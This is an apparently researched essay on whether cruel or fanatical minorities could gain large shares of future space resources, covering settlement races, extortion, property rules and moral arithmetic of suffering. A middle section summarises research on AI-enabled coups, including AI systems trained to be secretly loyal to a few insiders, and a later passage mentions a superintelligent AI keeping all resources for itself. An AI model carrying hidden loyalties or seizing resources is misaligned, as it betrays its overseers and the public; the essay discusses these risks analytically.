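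So ruthlessness seems to help more with taking power inside a country than with holding off the rest of the world. Most of its disadvantages arise because other people can see what a ruthless actor does, remember it and join forces against him. They might not be able to do this across interstellar distances.

### A race for empty space

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) gives the bleakest picture of such a race. Hanson, an economist, imagines settlers who land at a star, build up resources there and launch "seeds" towards other stars. Nobody enforces property rights in empty territory, so the first seed to land gets the star. Settlers have different goals and are free to pursue them, and the process lasts long enough for the fastest settlers to end up in front.

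At the front, where every star is still free, the number of new colonies that each colony founds is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources it has gathered, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. Suppose a colony waits until it has 1,000,000 units, a seed costs 100, and one in 1,000 survives. It will found 10 new colonies. A less patient rival could leave with just over 100,000 units and found barely more than one, but it would get to the next star sooner. Somebody else could then overtake the rival with faster, more expensive seeds. The front stops speeding up only when no colony can spare anything more for speed, and on average exactly one seed from each colony survives to found another.

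Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Settlers who pause to build a lasting civilization drop out of the leading wave, and others who fall behind hurry to catch up. The model leaves out changing technology and barely covers slower waves of settlers with different values, who might use the resources left behind.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that are easy to confuse. In the first, every group would rather expand slowly and live well, but each fears losing territory to the others. They would all gain from an agreement to slow down, though it may be hard to enforce. In the second, some actors, whom Carlsmith calls "locusts", want expansion for its own sake and would gain nothing from such an agreement. Others could stop them only by keeping them from arising or growing, which might require frightening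 amounts of central control.

Carl Shulman's argument from 2012, which came up earlier in connection with ambitious altruists, is that a patient and benign civilization would lose almost nothing to such rivals:

1. It does not have to enjoy its resources along the way. It can expand about as fast as anyone, and start creating good lives only when there is little left to claim.
2. Carrying this plan weighs almost nothing. A probe already needs an enormous store of information to navigate and build. Instructions about what to do later might add a billionth to that store and slow the probe by a trillionth. After 10 billion light years it would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or less than four days. Collisions and uneven gaps between stars would matter far more.
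3. The race ends. In an endless universe even a trillionth would eventually be decisive, but the expansion of our universe puts everything beyond a few billion light years out of reach.
4. The plan need not decay. Animals mutate as they reproduce, but computers can compare copies and correct errors, so the probes' descendants are unlikely to turn into locusts by accident.
5. Burning resources for speed makes less and less sense as unclaimed territory runs out. The benign civilization can stop and use what it has left, while the locusts keep burning theirs.

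This is a good answer to the claim that kind values must lose, but it requires a lot of the civilization. The civilization must postpone nearly everything it cares about, perhaps for billions of years, and then actually stop postponing it. It must also be able to defend its territory afterwards. And it must start on time, which may be difficult for people who want to think carefully before they settle the universe.

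Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculated the physical limit on how fast a group can launch probes. If the group makes a fraction f of its matter into probes and converts the rest into launch energy without waste, the probes travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. The table applies this formula to a journey of a billion light years.

| Share of matter used as fuel | Speed, as a fraction of light speed | Arrival after a beam of light |
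|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.866 | 155 million years |
| 90% | 0.995 | 5 million years |
| 99% | 0.99995 | 50,000 years |

A civilization that held back half its launch resources for comfort would lose every distant galaxy to a rival that did not. But it could match that rival without giving up much comfort. Sandberg finds that powering even a very fast expansion takes very few resources compared with what lies within reach. Dust and radiation also limit useful speeds, so beyond a certain point more fuel helps little.

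The outcome of Sandberg's race depends more on starting resources than on single-mindedness. If two groups start together with mature technology and can see each other's plans, the richer one can win every target. The poorer one needs surprise, so it has a reason to launch early and in secret, which a ruthless group might be more willing to do. Rushing straight to a target can also be a mistake. In one example, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources reaches a target 200 light years away in 240 years. Its poorer rival would need 361 years if it went directly, but only 214 if it first harvested nearby stars for fuel.

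Shulman's argument applies equally to patient altruists and patient sadists. Competition for resources favours people who can postpone everything except gaining more, whether they are cruel or kind. Forethought's essay similarly argues that patient people save more, whatever their cause. At a 5% return, someone who spends 1% of his wealth each year will be nearly 19 times as rich after a century as someone who started with the same amount and spent 4%. Altruists and believers in a thousand-year empire may both be unusually patient.

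The outcome also depends heavily on whether the racers can make rules. Hanson (2008) argues that the mix of greedy and restrained settlers will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Sandberg adds that groups can no longer enforce coordination once they are far apart, so bad or missing ground rules could still lead to enormous waste. He assumes that settled territory is safe because its owner could destroy it rather than give it up, so an invader would end up with a loss. That threat would not deter a fanatic who would rather see a galaxy destroyed than controlled by heretics.

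### Getting resources by threats

An actor who can't win a competition for resources may still be able to extort them from others. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice does not. Alice threatens to mistreat a large number of them unless Bob hands over resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. She can do this without being cruel, as long as she is indifferent to the animals and knows that Bob cares about them.

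Suppose that Alice would lose 1 unit of resources by mistreating the animals and that Bob would give up 50 to prevent it. If he thinks there is a 20% chance that she will do it, he should be willing to give up as many as 10 to keep them safe. But if he refuses, she would lose 1 unit and gain nothing by carrying out the threat, so he may doubt that she would do it unless she can bind herself to it. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the longer essay, suggests that future groups could bind themselves by modifying their own minds or making binding commitments.

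A sadist has less need of such devices, because he would be glad to carry out the threat. But that also means his promise to spare the animals isn't credible, and Bob has no reason to pay if he expects the sadist to hurt them anyway. Today this probably makes an indifferent, businesslike extortionist more successful than a sadistic one. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make iron-clad contracts possible, which would be good for honest trade but would also let a sadist bind himself to spare the animals if Bob pays.

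Bob's best defence is a firm policy of never giving in to threats. If Alice knows about it in advance, she has no reason to threaten him. If she has already bound herself to carry out her threat, or thinks he is bluffing, the animals suffer and nobody gains. Threats are therefore worse than ordinary theft, because a thief may spend Bob's resources on something he doesn't mind, while Alice carries out her threat by creating what he hates most.

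MacAskill and Moorhouse think that people with the right moral views may be less willing than others to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources even if nobody ever carried out a threat. As with spite, their broad concern makes this worse, because an extortionist can threaten something they care about in any galaxy. Laws against threats would help, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think it isn't obvious that such a system would be stable or acceptable to everyone. They say they have not studied the problem closely. There is little public research on it, partly because writing about threats might encourage them.

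North Korea gives some idea of how much a weak actor can gain through extortion. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. It received much of the oil but never the reactors, and the deal collapsed within a decade. Its weapons have protected the regime from invasion, but South Koreans are still more than 20 times richer than North Koreans. Threats have helped the regime survive far more than they have helped it grow, but survival may be all a cruel regime needs to keep its territory forever.

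### Soldiers who cannot refuse

Every ruler so far has depended on other people to carry out his orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways this restrains governments. If a ruler mistreats his soldiers and police, or the people they come from, they may overthrow him or stand aside while somebody else does. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed within three days.

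This protection is unreliable. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, and other soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly more. Althaus and his co-authors note that peaceful protest has brought down many governments but none of the most totalitarian ones. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge.

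AI could remove the protection altogether. A 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which Davidson discusses in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), describes three dangers. Most directly, a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally, then order them to arrest the legislature without needing any officer to agree. Second, a few people at an AI company could train its systems to be secretly loyal to them. Governments and armies would adopt these systems without knowing about the loyalty, which would show only when the plotters needed it. Third, a small group with exclusive access to much better AI than anyone else's could have the equivalent of a huge staff of planners, hackers and propagandists, none of whom would leak the plan.

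The main change AI brings is in how many accomplices a coup needs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how AI companies use their own most advanced systems, points out that a traditional coup needs many human conspirators, while an AI-enabled one might need only a few. It adds that a company could gain such power without planning to, if a government came to depend on its systems for critical operations. An automated army would also be a tempting target for hackers because, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes, a cyber-attack can give the attacker control of the weapons, not just disable them.

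The same paper explains how a small lead could turn into dominance. If two economies double every year and one is a year ahead, it stays twice as large. If their growth rates rise over time, the ratio between them increases, even though both follow the same path. Suppose an economy's size is 1 divided by the years left until some date, which is 10 years away for the leader and 11 for the follower. The leader is 10% larger at first, twice as large after 9 years, and 11 times as large after 9.9 years. No real economy could follow this curve to the end. A coalition that could easily have contained the leader at the start might be unable to do so by then.

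Advanced AI would also reduce several of the old handicaps. AI workers don't emigrate, and a regime that drives away its scientists may not need them. Althaus and his co-authors suggest that a fanatic's AI systems might profess his ideology to him while privately reasoning from evidence, so he could keep his dogma without suffering the consequences of its errors. They also think that fanatics who insist on AI that really shares their false beliefs would fall behind competitors with truth-seeking AI.

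However, if a coup needs manipulation and computing power more than bloodshed, people who would never order a massacre might attempt a coup, so a readiness to kill would give less of an advantage. Successful plotters would then probably be less cruel on average, though there might be more of them.

Machines could also be built to refuse orders, which might be an improvement on soldiers, who have obeyed many murderous ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that commanders will feel pressure to replace people with faster and cheaper systems, and that refusing to do so may look irresponsible. It asks whether such systems can leave room for the human disobedience that mattered in the history of nuclear weapons. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and reported it as one,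 against procedure. Petrov could disobey without anyone having planned for it, but someone must decide to give a machine that ability, and a ruler who plans to give murderous orders has every reason not to.

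## Whether ordinary acquisition rules would let such a minority claim vast resources

A cruel person might get a galaxy without force by buying it, reaching it first, or receiving it as his fair share of unowned resources. How much he could get in these ways depends on the acquisition rule.

Suppose 1,000 people each have a claim to 0.1% of all the resources within reach. Soon 900 of them have everything they want. The other 100 have unbounded wants, and five of them are cruel or fanatical and would use whatever they got to make others suffer. These numbers are only illustrative, but they allow different rules to be compared.

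### Equal shares that nobody can sell

If nobody can sell a share, the five cruel people hold 0.5%. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues for a rule like this. It responds to *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China delay superintelligent AI until 2040. In the scenario's epilogue, people receive claims to space and can trade them for property on Earth, so those who were already rich end up with far more space than everyone else. The post proposes a ban on selling the claims, borrowing against them or leasing them for a thousand years. It compares this to bans on selling organs, and to American Social Security benefits, which people cannot sign over to someone else. The post is about inequality, but the same ban would also stop cruel people from buying other people's claims.

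The ban has some gaps. A commenter on the post pointed out that if later rounds gave each person another share, people could copy themselves first to get more. If each of the five cruel people made 999 copies of himself, they and their copies would make up 5,000 of 5,995 people and get 83% of the next round. The post's author suggests counting a person and all their copies as one person. A dictator could also tell his subjects how to use their shares without buying any.

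If harmful views are common, the people who hold them could get vast resources even without a market. Althaus and his co-authors estimated that 6–12% of humanity are ideological fanatics. If that is right, equal shares would give fanatics 6–12% of everything, including those who had never sought resources on that scale. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* objected to handing large parts of the universe to fanatics. Another person replied that the scenario bans slavery and torture, and that agreeing to live and let live has worked better than religious war. The same person expected dogmatic settlers to change their beliefs within a few hundred years. Another commenter doubted this because a believer could tell his AI to keep him faithful.

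### Equal shares that people can sell

Now suppose people can sell their shares. The 900 satisfied people have little use for distant stars, so they sell nearly everything. If the 100 buyers have equal budgets, each ends up with about 1%. The five cruel buyers then hold about 5% between them, ten times their original share, without having stolen anything or broken a promise.

A buyer can acquire most of a resource without being especially rich. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a multi-millionaire who badly wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait on it. He could probably get most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have his money. The cruel buyers get a smaller share of what they want than the coin collector does, because 95 other people want the same galaxies.

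The 5% depends on several assumptions, and the table shows what happens when one of them changes.

| Assumption | Share held by the five cruel people |
|---|---|
| The satisfied sell nearly everything, and the 100 buyers have equal budgets | about 5% |
| The satisfied sell only half of what they own | 2.75% |
| 500 people have unbounded wants | about 1% |
| Only 20 people have unbounded wants | about 25% |
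| One cruel buyer has 100 times the budget of each other buyer | about 48% |
| One of the other 95 buyers has 100 times the budget of each other buyer | about 3% |

The cruel buyers in this example benefit from how few people want galaxies, because they have fewer competitors. Inequality makes the result less predictable. If each of the 100 buyers were equally likely to be the very rich one, the cruel buyers would still get 5% on average, but they would have a one-in-twenty chance of getting nearly half. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on wealth after the arrival of advanced AI, considers a future in which a few immortal trillionaires control most of the reachable universe. Their character would then matter a great deal.

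The buyers may also have too little to offer. If all 1,000 people are equally wealthy on Earth and the 100 buyers spend everything they have, each of the 900 sellers becomes only 11% richer. Even a person with no plans for their share might refuse to sell a thousandth of the universe for that. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* doubted that there would be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell, and added that some people would keep their share so that new life there could worship them.

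This is a good reason to doubt that satisfied people would sell nearly everything for money. But buyers could offer other things. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to differ in how much they care about where resources are and when they can use them. Someone who cares about the Milky Way but not other galaxies might swap all his distant claims for a buyer's nearby ones. A cruel buyer who cared only about the total amount would accept, and both would think they had gained.

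People might also sell before they know what they want. The LessWrong post compares free trade in galaxies to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Most people sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the economy. Many of the sellers were poor and needed the money. People in a very rich civilization would have less reason to hurry, but they would know even less about what they were selling. The AI Futures Project suggests a waiting period before anyone can sell, but admits this is somewhat paternalistic. If 400 of the 900 realised during the wait that they wanted more, the cruel would end up with about 1%.

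### When sellers refuse or attach conditions

Sellers might refuse to deal with cruel buyers if they could recognise them. A seller would lose almost nothing by refusing, since 95 other people want his galaxies, but the refusals would have almost no effect unless nearly every seller joined in. The five cruel buyers have enough money for 4.5% of the total, which is what 45 sellers own. If 800 of the 900 sellers turned them away, the cruel buyers could still buy just as much from the remaining 100.

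The boycott starts to work only when fewer than 45 sellers will deal with the cruel buyers. At that point the buyers have more money than they can spend at the usual price, so they will offer more. If only ten willing sellers were left, each could get over four times the usual price, which would tempt other sellers to break the boycott. A cruel buyer could also send someone respectable to buy for him.

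Conditions of sale could work better, because sellers would not need to know who was cruel. They could attach a ban on torture to everything they sold, binding on every later owner. Cruel buyers who expected someone to enforce the ban would have little reason to buy, and might keep only their original 0.5%. Those who expected no enforcement would sign and get their 5%. A later section discusses whether anyone could enforce such conditions.

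### One in N and ten in N

MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if 1 in N people have altruistic preferences when the bargaining takes place, something like 10 in N of the people with roughly linear preferences will have them. So if one person in 1,000 is an altruist, about one in 100 of those with roughly linear preferences would be.

The same tenfold increase can happen to harmful views, because it depends only on who drops out. If a tenth of all people have linear wants, and everyone who holds some view is in that tenth, the view is ten times as common there as in the whole population. Five altruists among the 1,000 would go from 0.5% of the population to 5% of the 100 people with linear wants, and so would the five cruel people.

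However, the increase is smaller if many cruel people are easily satisfied. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 people are cruel, and 45 of those want only a few victims each. Cruel people are then 5% of the population, and the remaining five are also 5% of those with unbounded wants, so there is no increase. For sadists, whose wants mostly seem to have limits, the factor may be close to one or even below it. It could be near ten for fanatics whose creed requires every galaxy, but nobody has counted them. The guess is also about numbers of people, so it applies to shares of territory only if their budgets are about equal.

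Once cruel people with linear wants had their 5%, others would find it hard to buy them out. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people with linear wants have little to gain from trading with one another, because each has a use for everything they own. In their example, two people who care about worship but serve different gods have little to offer each other, although either could make a good deal with an environmentalist.

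### Auctions

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander explains that the AI Futures Project kept galaxy auctions out of its scenario's main text because it feared policymakers in Washington would find them too strange. An auction for money would work much like a free market in shares, with the main difference that the money would go to whoever ran the auction. The 900 satisfied people would not bid for distant galaxies, and if the other 100 had equal budgets, the cruel would get 5%.

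A fairer-looking version would give everyone the same number of tokens, which they could spend only on bids for space and could not sell. This would not keep the cruel at 0.5% either. Suppose the 900 spend all their tokens on the nearest 1% of the territory to stay close to home. The other 100 then divide the remaining 99%, and the cruel get about 4.95%. To prevent this, the organisers would have to give each person the same mix of near and distant territory and forbid swaps.

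### First possession

Under first possession, whoever first reaches and occupies unclaimed territory owns it. A cruel claimant pays nobody, and the 900 satisfied people get nothing for the territory they leave unclaimed. If the other 100 all start together and expand equally fast, the cruel again end up with 5%.

Timing affects the result much more here than under the other rules. Suppose each claimant's territory doubles every year until nothing is left to claim. If the five cruel people start three years early, each will always have eight times as much as each of the others, and together they will end up with 30% of the territory. A ten-year lead would give them 98%. If they start three years late, they will get less than 1%.

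Growth like this is plausible only near the beginning, when machines are building more machines out of asteroids. Over longer distances, nobody can travel faster than light, so a ten-year lead gives a head start of at most ten light years, which is negligible on a journey of a billion. First possession is therefore most dangerous inside the Solar System. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company could use unowned resources there to turn a temporary lead in technology into a permanent one. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* similarly summarises one of its claims as saying that whoever first starts a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun, would have a good chance of becoming unbeatable.

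Claimants would start from unequal positions. Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) argues that a long American push to deregulate space let one company, SpaceX, dominate it. SpaceX's stock market launch in June 2026 made Elon Musk the first dollar trillionaire, and he announced plans for 100,000 satellites. This shows how far ahead a single claimant can be before anyone has agreed on the rules, though it doesn't suggest anything about cruelty.

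Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) says that a free-for-all could also favour people who want only to acquire and consume, for reasons covered in the previous section's discussion of races.

### What the law allows now

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 seems to rule out first possession. Article II forbids "national appropriation" of outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying them, or in any other way. But Common Wealth's *Star Wars* describes disputes over whether the ban applies to private owners as well as states, and whether it covers material that somebody has already dug up.

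A 2015 United States law lets citizens own and sell what they extract from asteroids and other celestial bodies, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed laws with a similar aim. These laws do not grant ownership of an asteroid itself, but that limit would barely hinder a cruel claimant who wanted to turn one into computers, because he could extract and own all of its material.

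A United Nations working group is trying to agree on principles for such activities. *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (July 2025), by the group's chair and vice-chair, Freeland and Ahmed, repeats the treaty's ban on national appropriation. The draft would limit the activities to peaceful purposes and require states to authorise and supervise private companies. Square brackets mark wording the members have not settled. One bracketed phrase would have states take "ethical" considerations into account, "as appropriate", when they authorise a company. Another would exclude solar energy from the definition of space resources, although a prison full of digital minds would need energy more than any other resource.

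The group had still not agreed on a text in April 2026. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, the group planned to circulate a consolidated draft by early September, meet again on 24 September and reach consensus by 2027. Some members want the text to include a statement that the principles create no binding obligations.

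A company could probably follow the settled parts of the 2025 draft and still run such a prison, as long as it used no weapons, left no debris and didn't interfere with anyone else's activities. The supervising state could refuse permission under its own laws, but the draft doesn't clearly require this. This is unsurprising because the diplomats are thinking about ice on the Moon. Nobody knows whether any of these rules will still apply when people can reach other stars.

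### Allocation by states

Governments might divide space among themselves, as Spain and Portugal once divided the Atlantic. Suppose the 1,000 people live in ten countries of 100 people each, and every country gets a tenth of the territory. In a democracy, other voters could easily outvote the five cruel people. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that majorities might ban things that only a minority values highly, but a majority could use the same power to ban torture. If one of the five is a dictator, however, he controls 10% of the territory, 100 times his equal share.

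Althaus and his co-authors list three states as fanatical regimes, Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together these states have about 2% of the world's people, so they would get about 2% of space if governments divided it by population, and well under 1% if they divided it by economic output. Both shares are smaller than what cruel people get in most of the market examples. But the list could change before governments divide space. India and China each have about 17% of the world's people, and a fanatical takeover of one country that size would matter far more than the three current cases combined.

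### Force

All these rules assume that the strong will respect other people's claims. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that property has always depended on somebody's power to protect it, and gives the example of the Spaniards taking the Aztecs' gold. It predicts that a superintelligent AI will care no more about human property records than the Spaniards did about Aztec ownership. If the AI kept everything for itself, no human would get any resources, including cruel people.

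Scott Alexander replied that existing wealth might carry over if AI systems keep following their developers' instructions and the law. He reasoned that the people in charge would be rich and would want to keep the current system, and that nobody would have much time to replace it. But *Dos Capital* questions whether even property on Earth will stay secure, let alone property on the scale of galaxies.

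If force decides who gets the resources, one person will probably take everything. Suppose each of the 100 people with unbounded wants is equally likely to win. The five cruel people among them then have a 5% chance of getting all the resources, which on average gives them as much as a guaranteed 5% share. But if one of them won, nobody outside his control would be left to bargain for his victims or rescue them. The chance of a cruel winner would also be higher than 5% if ruthlessness helps people seize power, as it sometimes seems to within a country.

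### Nobody has to say what it is for

None of these rules requires anyone to find out what a claimant means to do with the territory. A seller wants a good price, an auctioneer wants the highest bid, and the first settler to arrive answers to nobody. Buying land on Earth is similar. A man who buys a remote farm need not explain what he plans to do in the barn, but the police can enter it if they hear screams.

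The epilogue to the AI Futures Project's scenario includes one partial exception, a plan to reserve 10% of resources for people who have behaved altruistically. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* objects that people could easily game this reward, and a patient sadist would surely act kindly for a few years to get a galaxy. Even if the plan worked perfectly, it would only reduce the share going to cruel people in the example from 5% to 4.5%, because the other 90% of resources would still go to whoever could buy them.

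Handing out space in stages might help more. The AI Futures Project has considered distributing 10% now, 10% in a century and another 10% in a millennium, and the LessWrong post suggests starting with everything within 1,000 light years. Suppose the five cruel people bought 5% of the first tenth. If others saw what they did with it and shut them out of every later round, the five would end up with 0.5% of the whole. But people would need a way to see what happened inside the first holdings, and a cruel owner who knew they were watching could behave well until the last round.

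## Whether a small cruel share could outweigh a benign majority

In most versions of the example with 1,000 claimants, the five cruel people ended up with around 5% of everything within reach. Whether that is enough to outweigh the good in the rest depends on how much of their share they spend on cruelty, and on how bad a star system full of suffering is compared with how good one full of happy people is.

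### The break-even share

Suppose cruel actors hold a share s of all resources and spend a fraction f of it on making others suffer. The rest of their holding counts for nothing, good or bad. Everyone else holds 1 − s and creates one unit of good with each unit of resources. Suffering weighs r times as much, so each unit of resources spent on it cancels the good from r units spent well. The total value is

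(1 − s) − s·f·r

which is negative when

s > 1 / (1 + f·r)

| Weight of suffering (r) | Fraction spent on it (f) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 99 | 100% | 1% |
| 99 | 10% | about 9% |
| 99 | 1% | about 50% |
| 1,000 | 1% | about 9% |

Only the product of f and r matters. A cruel group with 5% of all resources needs a product above 19 to outweigh the good that everyone else does. If nobody could sell a share, the five would hold 0.5% and would need a product above 199.

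The part of the cruel holding not used for torment may have value too. The fanatic in an earlier example filled most of his galaxy with the faithful, who might be happy. If their lives count as much as anyone's, the torment has to take up more than 1/(1 + r) of all resources to outweigh the good, or 1% when r is 99.

r can be large even without giving pain special weight, because it also depends on what the majority do with their resources. If most people's wants are satiable, they may leave their distant galaxies empty or fill them with things that do nobody much good. Suppose r would be 1 if all the majority's resources produced something of value, but only 1% of them do. The average good per unit is then a hundredth as large, r is 100, and a cruel share of 1% is enough to cancel the good the majority produce.

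Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) give a reason to take this possibility seriously in *No Easy Eutopia*, where they argue that the best uses of resources probably create far more value per unit than almost any others, and that the vast majority of possible uses are worth essentially nothing. Someone who wants as much suffering as possible has a reason to look for the most efficient way to produce it, while someone who collects galaxies has no reason to do the same for happiness. But cruel people can be wasteful too. A fanatic who insists on punishing his enemies in their own bodies, on a replica of their own planet, will produce much less suffering with a star's resources than he could.

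### Whether pain is cheaper to produce than pleasure

If both sides were as efficient as possible, r would depend partly on how much energy it takes to produce pain and pleasure. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) imagines one computer designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per joule, and another designed to do the same for pain. By default, Shulman expects them to be equally efficient.

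The worst human pains do seem much stronger than the best pleasures, but Shulman attributes this imbalance to evolution. An animal that dies of an injury loses all its future offspring, while one that mates gains only a few, so it makes sense for injury to be more painful than mating is pleasurable. A designer would not have to copy that imbalance, and could perhaps build minds with pleasures far more intense than any person has felt.

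The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* accepts that an animal usually loses more by dying than it gains by mating, but questions the assumption that pleasure and pain are symmetrical. Perhaps animals are driven by needs that feel bad until they are met, and the best possible state is to need nothing. Epicurus held a similar view. If this is right, pleasure cannot exceed contentment, while pain has no matching limit.

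People's reports of their own experience conflict. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote him but doubt that he would have. The reply from the Center for Reducing Suffering cites the meditator Roger Thisdell, who has felt many kinds of intense bliss and still denies that pleasure is anything positive. Neither man had experienced anything close to the extremes Shulman has in mind.

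Knutsson (2017) points out that Shulman compares finished machines and leaves out the difficulty of making them, and that a pain machine may be easier to build or need fewer resources. That is plausible, since a burn hurts nearly everybody, while what makes people happy differs from person to person and often wears off. But this advantage should shrink as the scale grows, because a civilization that fills a galaxy with copies of one design has to work out the design only once.

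Knutsson also warns against confusing efficiency with intensity. The most efficient way to produce pain might be to give a mild ache to an enormous number of minds. A sadist who wants his victims to scream would use more resources on each of them and produce less total pain with the same resources. But many people think that no number of mild aches is as bad as one person's torture. They would give the sadist's prison a higher r than the more efficient one.

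None of this supports a particular number. For ideal machines, it is reasonable to start by assuming that pain and pleasure take equal resources to produce. The arguments against that assumption mostly suggest that pain would take somewhat fewer, but they do not show that pleasure would take 99 times as many resources as pain.

### Whether suffering counts for more

The rest of r is a moral judgment about how much pain counts relative to pleasure. If a unit of resources can produce three times as much pain as pleasure, and pain counts ten times as much, then r is 30 and the break-even share is about 3% when f is 1. This moral weight is easy to count twice. Someone who defines a unit of pain as the amount that one unit of pleasure would make up for has already included the weight in the unit, and should not then multiply by ten.

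On a symmetric view, equal amounts of pleasure and pain cancel out. In a forum comment, the philosopher Timmerman says that symmetry should be the default unless somebody argues for a specific asymmetry, and that evolution can explain why animals try harder to avoid pain than to get pleasure. Negative-leaning views give pain more weight, but the weight varies from person to person, and there seems to be no principled way to choose a weight of 10 rather than 99.

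The most extreme negative view is that happiness can never make up for suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues for it partly by objecting to symmetry, the view that enough pleasure outweighs any pain. Symmetry implies that it would be right to torture some people for the enjoyment of a large enough crowd. Its defenders usually reply that such cases are unrealistic. The Center answers that people face a similar choice whenever they could either prevent extreme suffering or create new happy lives. It adds that an empty galaxy is not a problem for anyone, because nobody is there to miss the happiness.

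These are serious arguments, but accepting them makes the break-even share useless. If r is infinite, the break-even share is zero, and a universe of happy people with one tortured prisoner is worse than an empty one. A single terrible accident would have the same effect, so the future would almost certainly be worse than nothing even if cruel people controlled none of it. Someone with this view should instead ask how much suffering cruel people would add.

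### When a few bad stars ruin the rest

We have assumed so far that a second galaxy of happy people is worth as much as the first. Many people doubt that. They would say that a wonderful civilization around one star is already a great success, and that repeating it a billion times adds little. On this kind of view, the total value of good things has an upper limit, and the effect of a small cruel share depends on how bad things are counted.

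Suppose the total value of good things has a limit of 1. The first happy star system contributes 0.5, and each further one closes half of the remaining gap. A star system in torment is as bad as the first happy one is good. About 10^22 stars are within reach, and suppose the cruel fill 1% of those star systems with torment.

| How the view adds up good and bad | Value of the future | When it becomes negative |
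|---|---|---|
| No limit, every star counts the same | 98% of the maximum | Torment around more than half of the stars |
| Subtract bad from good, then apply the limit | almost 1 | Torment around more than half of the stars |
| Separate limits of 1 for good and −1 for bad | almost 0 | Torment around more than half of the stars |
| A limit of 1 for good and no limit for bad | about −5 × 10^19 | Torment around three stars |

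The last two rows show why *No Easy Eutopia* finds that a tiny amount of bad can ruin a whole future. In its example, one part in 10^22 goes wrong, about one star's worth, and the future loses half its value. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it more natural to add up good and bad separately than to subtract the bad from the good first. They also doubt that suffering has a lower limit, since however terrible a future is, twice as much suffering would surely make it worse. These views support the last row, where a cruel minority matters most.

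Subtracting first has an odd result of its own. Imagine a million galaxies of torment, with exactly enough happy galaxies to balance them. This future is worth nothing, but one more happy star system would take it halfway to the best possible value. It seems wrong that such a small change could matter so much. (A limit on the value of the whole universe, including any aliens, would make little difference. Humanity's part would be so small that each of its stars would count about the same.)

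Adding up goods and bads separately is hard to apply, however, because it requires a rule for what counts as a separate bad. If every painful moment counts, ordinary toothaches across 10^22 star systems would be enough to ruin a future with no sadists in it. If only whole lives count, an unbearable year in a happy life doesn't count as a bad. The views that give the most weight to a small cruel share also imply that nearly every other large future is bad, which is a reason to be cautious about those views.

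A single value of r leaves out a great deal of disagreement between moral views, and averaging the views gives unstable results. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with three views, each given a one-third chance of being right. On all three, the best possible future is worth 1. The worst is worth −1 on two of them and −10,000 on the third. The average for the worst future is −3,334, so a chance of about 1 in 3,300 of getting it would cancel out the best future. But this assumes that 1 stands for the same amount of value on all three views, which Moorhouse and MacAskill reject. Under another method, the stakes are highest on the view that sets no limit on value, and a risky bid for the best future looks better than a safe but modest success.

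### How much of a cruel holding would go on cruelty

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* contains the best-known version of the worry about small shares, which is that even if fanatics control "merely 1% of the accessible universe", the result could be astronomical suffering. The claim is a single sentence with no calculation, but it is easy to check. One per cent of 10^22 stars is 10^20 stars. If fanatics used only one in a billion of those stars for punishment, they would still fill 100 billion star systems with suffering, about as many as there are in a galaxy, compared with the one planet where all the suffering in history has taken place.

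So the claim is right if fanatics with that much territory would want even a tiny part of it for punishment. It is much weaker than the claim that they would outweigh everyone else, which would require r to be about 100 billion if s is 1% and f is one in a billion. On a linear view, 100 billion star systems of torment could be the worst thing that ever happened and still make almost no difference to the total. Many people will see this as a reason not to add up a total at all.

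A sadist who needs to watch his victims would use only a tiny fraction, f, of his resources to torment them. If he owned a galaxy of 100 billion stars and kept his victims in one star system, f would be one in 100 billion. A fanatic with a fixed list of enemies might not need much more, unless he wanted to imprison them forever and saved his other stars as fuel for the prison. He might then eventually use nearly all his resources for torment, but only if he wanted that more than homes for the faithful.

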